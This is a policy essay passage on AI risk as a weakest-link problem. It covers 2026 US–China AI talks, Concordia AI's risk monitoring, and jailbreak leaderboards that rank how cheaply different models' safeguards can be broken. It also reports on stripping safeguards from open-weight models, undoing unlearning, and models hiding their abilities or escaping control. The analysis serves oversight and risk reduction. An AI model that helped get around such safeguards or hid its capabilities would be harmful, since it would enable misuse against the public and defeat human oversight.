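Deliberate misuse works differently, because attackers can choose their model. Suppose that all five models are equally capable, and that breaking the safeguards costs $300 for the model with the weakest ones and at least $100,000 for each of the others. An attacker who needs only one model pays $300. Making the weakest safeguards cost $10,000 more to break would raise that to $10,300, but the same increase for the strongest safeguards would leave it at $300.

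Models differ in capability, so the safeguards that matter are the weakest ones on any model that can plan an attack. A poorly protected model that can't do this adds little danger, though it becomes more worrying if its next version can.

### Which AI risks depend on the weakest developer

Only one developer needs to discover a safety method, provided that others can copy it. If one laboratory finds and publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is hiding its abilities, the rest don't have to repeat the research. But each developer still has to use the method, and where one careless developer is enough to cause harm, safety depends on the least careful one.

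Preventing the misuse of open-weight models is close to a pure weakest-effort good. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, explain that ordinary users don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because a professional team can do it once and publish the altered model for anyone to download. The largest models still take a lot of computing power to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues think the danger for now comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. They also warn that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases, even if each release looks acceptable on its own.

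Loss of control fits the five-developer example better. Tse and colleagues left it out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes the risk worse. Any developer with a sufficiently capable model could lose control of it, including during internal tests, and other countries might suffer the consequences even if they had never used it.

### How far apart developers are

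Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, the first of its kind in China to focus on catastrophic risks, measures these differences. It began in 2025 with models from 15 developers in China and elsewhere, and covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, it scores each model's capabilities and how safely it behaves, and publishes a risk index. Concordia AI is most concerned about models that combine high capability with low safety.

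The first results, in Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, showed that within a year the highest risk index had risen by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. Greater capability explains much of the increase. Models that reason before answering were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

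Safeguards also varied widely between models. The platform tested models against 31 jailbreaking methods, with higher scores for better protection. About 40% of models scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families, from Anthropic and OpenAI, stayed above 80 throughout. On one set of harmful biological questions, 15% of models refused more than four-fifths and 35% refused fewer than one-fifth.

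National differences were less clear. The index for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in three of the four areas. Risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan models in biology, but also for xAI's Grok in loss of control. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones except in biology.

Safeguards against misuse had improved by May 2026, but Concordia AI found that safety against loss of control had stagnated. Such stagnation increases the risk, because a model that stays equally hard to control becomes more dangerous as its abilities grow. In August, Concordia AI reported that risk had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. That rise may not be comparable with the percentages from 2025, because Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform less than a month before the report.

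Concordia AI has ties to the companies it measures. DeepSeek paid for one of its assessments, and Zhipu staff helped write the open-weight framework. Still, it ranked two American model families as the safest in 2025, and American testers have also found large differences between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreaking attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 the figure was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 tries with Google's model and about 50 with OpenAI's. Both companies are among the leaders, so the range across all developers is probably much wider.

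Some of the weakest safeguards are on American models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the safeguards on two of the four leading American models it tested withstood testing, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. A government worried about the least careful developer should therefore start with the developers it can regulate, because the rest are harder to influence.

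### Sharing safety methods with a rival

One way to raise a rival's safety standard is to lower its costs of meeting that standard. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, modelled participants who know their own costs but not those of others. In this model, lowering the likely costs of even one participant benefits all of them, because that participant can then do more. However, sharing safety knowledge to lower a rival's costs might also help it build more powerful AI.

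In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests a test for deciding what to share. Sheehan thinks that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it.

In the five-developer example, a technique that removed a quarter of the least safe developer's risk would cut the total risk from 31.4% to 27.2%. If the safest developer kept the technique for itself, the total would fall only to 31.3%. The downside is that the leader would lose three to six days of its lead, based on Alexander's estimates, if 2% more capability were worth about as much as 2% more computing power. Capability and computing power are different, so this only gives a sense of the scale.

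Filtering dangerous material out of training data easily passes Sheehan's test. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted later attempts to teach them dangerous skills far better than models made safe after training, and performed no worse on unrelated tasks. These results support Tencent's decision to limit its cybersecurity data. Although a user can still give a filtered model the missing information in a prompt, the alternatives are weaker. Some of the best methods make a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have undone them by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

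Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share safely. Sheehan warns that working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. A detailed test of whether a model can take over a computer network, for example, could also be used to train a model to do it. Where direct exchanges are too risky, Sheehan would limit talks to general approaches to testing.

Sharing also goes in both directions. The open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues came from China in November 2026 and is public. It advises developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, and so to set a lower threshold for danger than they would for a closed model. It also recommends reviewing whether a series of releases has moved that threshold. Such reviews would help with the weakness in DeepSeek's tiers, where each release can make the next easier to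 justify. But the framework is advice for all open-weight developers, not the company policy on intolerable risks that Zhipu promised at Seoul.

Scientists from both countries also have a forum for such work. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) had Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell on its steering committee alongside Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, two prominent Chinese scholars. Its principles include being able to interrupt an AI system and keeping humans in charge of it.

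None of this guarantees that a developer will use what it learns. FAR.AI's leaderboard came with a minimum standard for safeguards consisting only of defences other developers already used, so the two companies whose models broke didn't need new science to meet it. Gan's model also suggests that developers may use better safety methods as a reason to go faster.

### Each government's interest in staying in control

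Sheehan's broader proposal, "AI safety in parallel", relies on self-interest. Each government would reduce the risks from its own AI, whatever the other did, because it considered this essential to its security. Talks would help both do this better and let each see what the other was doing. Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now.

The case is strongest for loss of control, since a government whose own developers lose control of an AI system is likely to be among the first victims. The Chinese Communist Party has another reason to worry, because it wants no organisation or technology in China to escape its authority. Chinese testing has begun to reflect these concerns. In February 2026 the state think tank CAICT added loss of control, deception and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China.

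Self-interest gives a state less reason to make its AI safe when the victims are mostly foreign. If criminals use a Chinese open-weight model against foreign banks, Beijing suffers little harm, at least until somebody uses the model against a Chinese bank.

A government may also want safety but lack the means to secure it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a group with Chinese and British leaders, assessed how prepared 24 countries were. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker at testing models and checking whether developers complied. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, or for limiting what a deployed system may do. Shared tests would help such countries more than another declaration.

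Sheehan argues that the United States should not offer China more chips in return for safety measures, because safety requires sustained work and a government that regards it as a concession will do it half-heartedly. On this view, both countries might become safer, but each would do so because of its own fears, so the improvement would not count as a race to the top.

### The US–China talks of 2026

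After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would set up an official dialogue on AI. Wagner and Lindblad (2026) write in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that this promised to end a two-year freeze. The previous dialogue, in May 2024, led to an agreement later that year on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons.

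The United States and China described the purpose of the talks differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Preventing that spread is a weakest-effort problem, and an awkward one for China, whose developers publish their models for anyone to download. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety. But the Chinese experts whom Wagner and Lindblad quote mostly wanted cooperation on a few shared dangers rather than competition. One of them, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, said China would not accept being drawn passively into risk assessment systems that the United States had designed alone.

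Chinese and US officials discussed AI again in September, alongside trade consultations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Within days, Xi made a state visit to Washington, where the two countries agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The journalist Huizhong Wu saw no major breakthrough at the summit, although some experts thought its working groups could keep problems from escalating (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

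Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said that the two countries would use the dialogue there to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods would be the most useful step for raising the standards of the least careful developers. After the meeting, Bessent instead emphasised that the leaders had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence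 without defining it precisely.

The agreement on military decisions addresses a real danger, but it would be hard for each side to check whether the other complied. None of the announced terms requires a developer to test a model or hold one back. The incident channel would help mainly after something had gone wrong, for instance by letting one government tell the other that a malfunction was not an attack.

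The talks did not soften the competition over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes export controls as one of the main remaining disputes. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, and he saw no conflict between this and the agreement on military AI. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

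The dialogue's greatest value so far may be the information it provides. Sheehan points out that leaders who know nothing of a rival's precautions will assume that it takes none. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that assumption can be enough to make both sides race when both would be better off slowing down. Officials cannot verify a rival's promises by talking, but they can often tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk.

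### Whether more AI powers make the world safer

Talks are simplest when only two countries build frontier AI. If more do, their governments may be able to restrain one another, but each new developer also adds a possible source of accidents.

Supporters of wide access to AI worry about concentrated power. Tse and colleagues count the diffusion of power as a benefit of open-weight models, because these models let more countries build, study and govern AI. Defenders can also run them on their own computers instead of depending on a few suppliers. A state that faces several capable rivals may hesitate to use AI to coerce them. Competitors also have reason to find each other's mistakes, as Anthropic's researchers did with GLM-5.3.

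Diversity can also limit accidents. Tse and colleagues note that when many applications are built on the same few models, a single flaw can cause failures in all of them. More developers would reduce this danger if they worked independently. A new developer that trained its model on another's outputs would add less diversity.

In the five-developer example, adding a sixth developer with a 4% risk would raise the chance of catastrophe from 31.4% to 34.2%. To make up for this, the newcomer would have to reduce the other five's combined risk to 28.6%, which seems possible if it exposed their mistakes. A sixth developer with a 20% risk would raise the total to 45.2%, and would have to cut the others' combined risk by more than half, to 14.3%.

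Competition may raise the others' risk. In Armstrong's model, extra teams usually make the winner less careful, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting fixed resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. More powers also mean more chances for misunderstanding. Wagner and Lindblad quote Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who fears that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Clearing up such a mistake requires a channel between each pair of powers, so two powers need one channel and five need ten.

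Whether rivals can check one another also depends on the threat. Fear of retaliation may deter a government from using AI against its neighbours, but it can't deter an accident and does little to deter a terrorist nobody can identify. People who mainly fear domination by one state or company therefore have reason to want several AI powers, while those who mainly fear accidents and misuse have reason to want few.

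Some of the benefits of having more powers do not require more developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has exposed failures in both American and Chinese models without building a frontier model. Other countries could test models in the same way if developers gave them access, though this testing would not protect them from a state that decided to use its AI against them.
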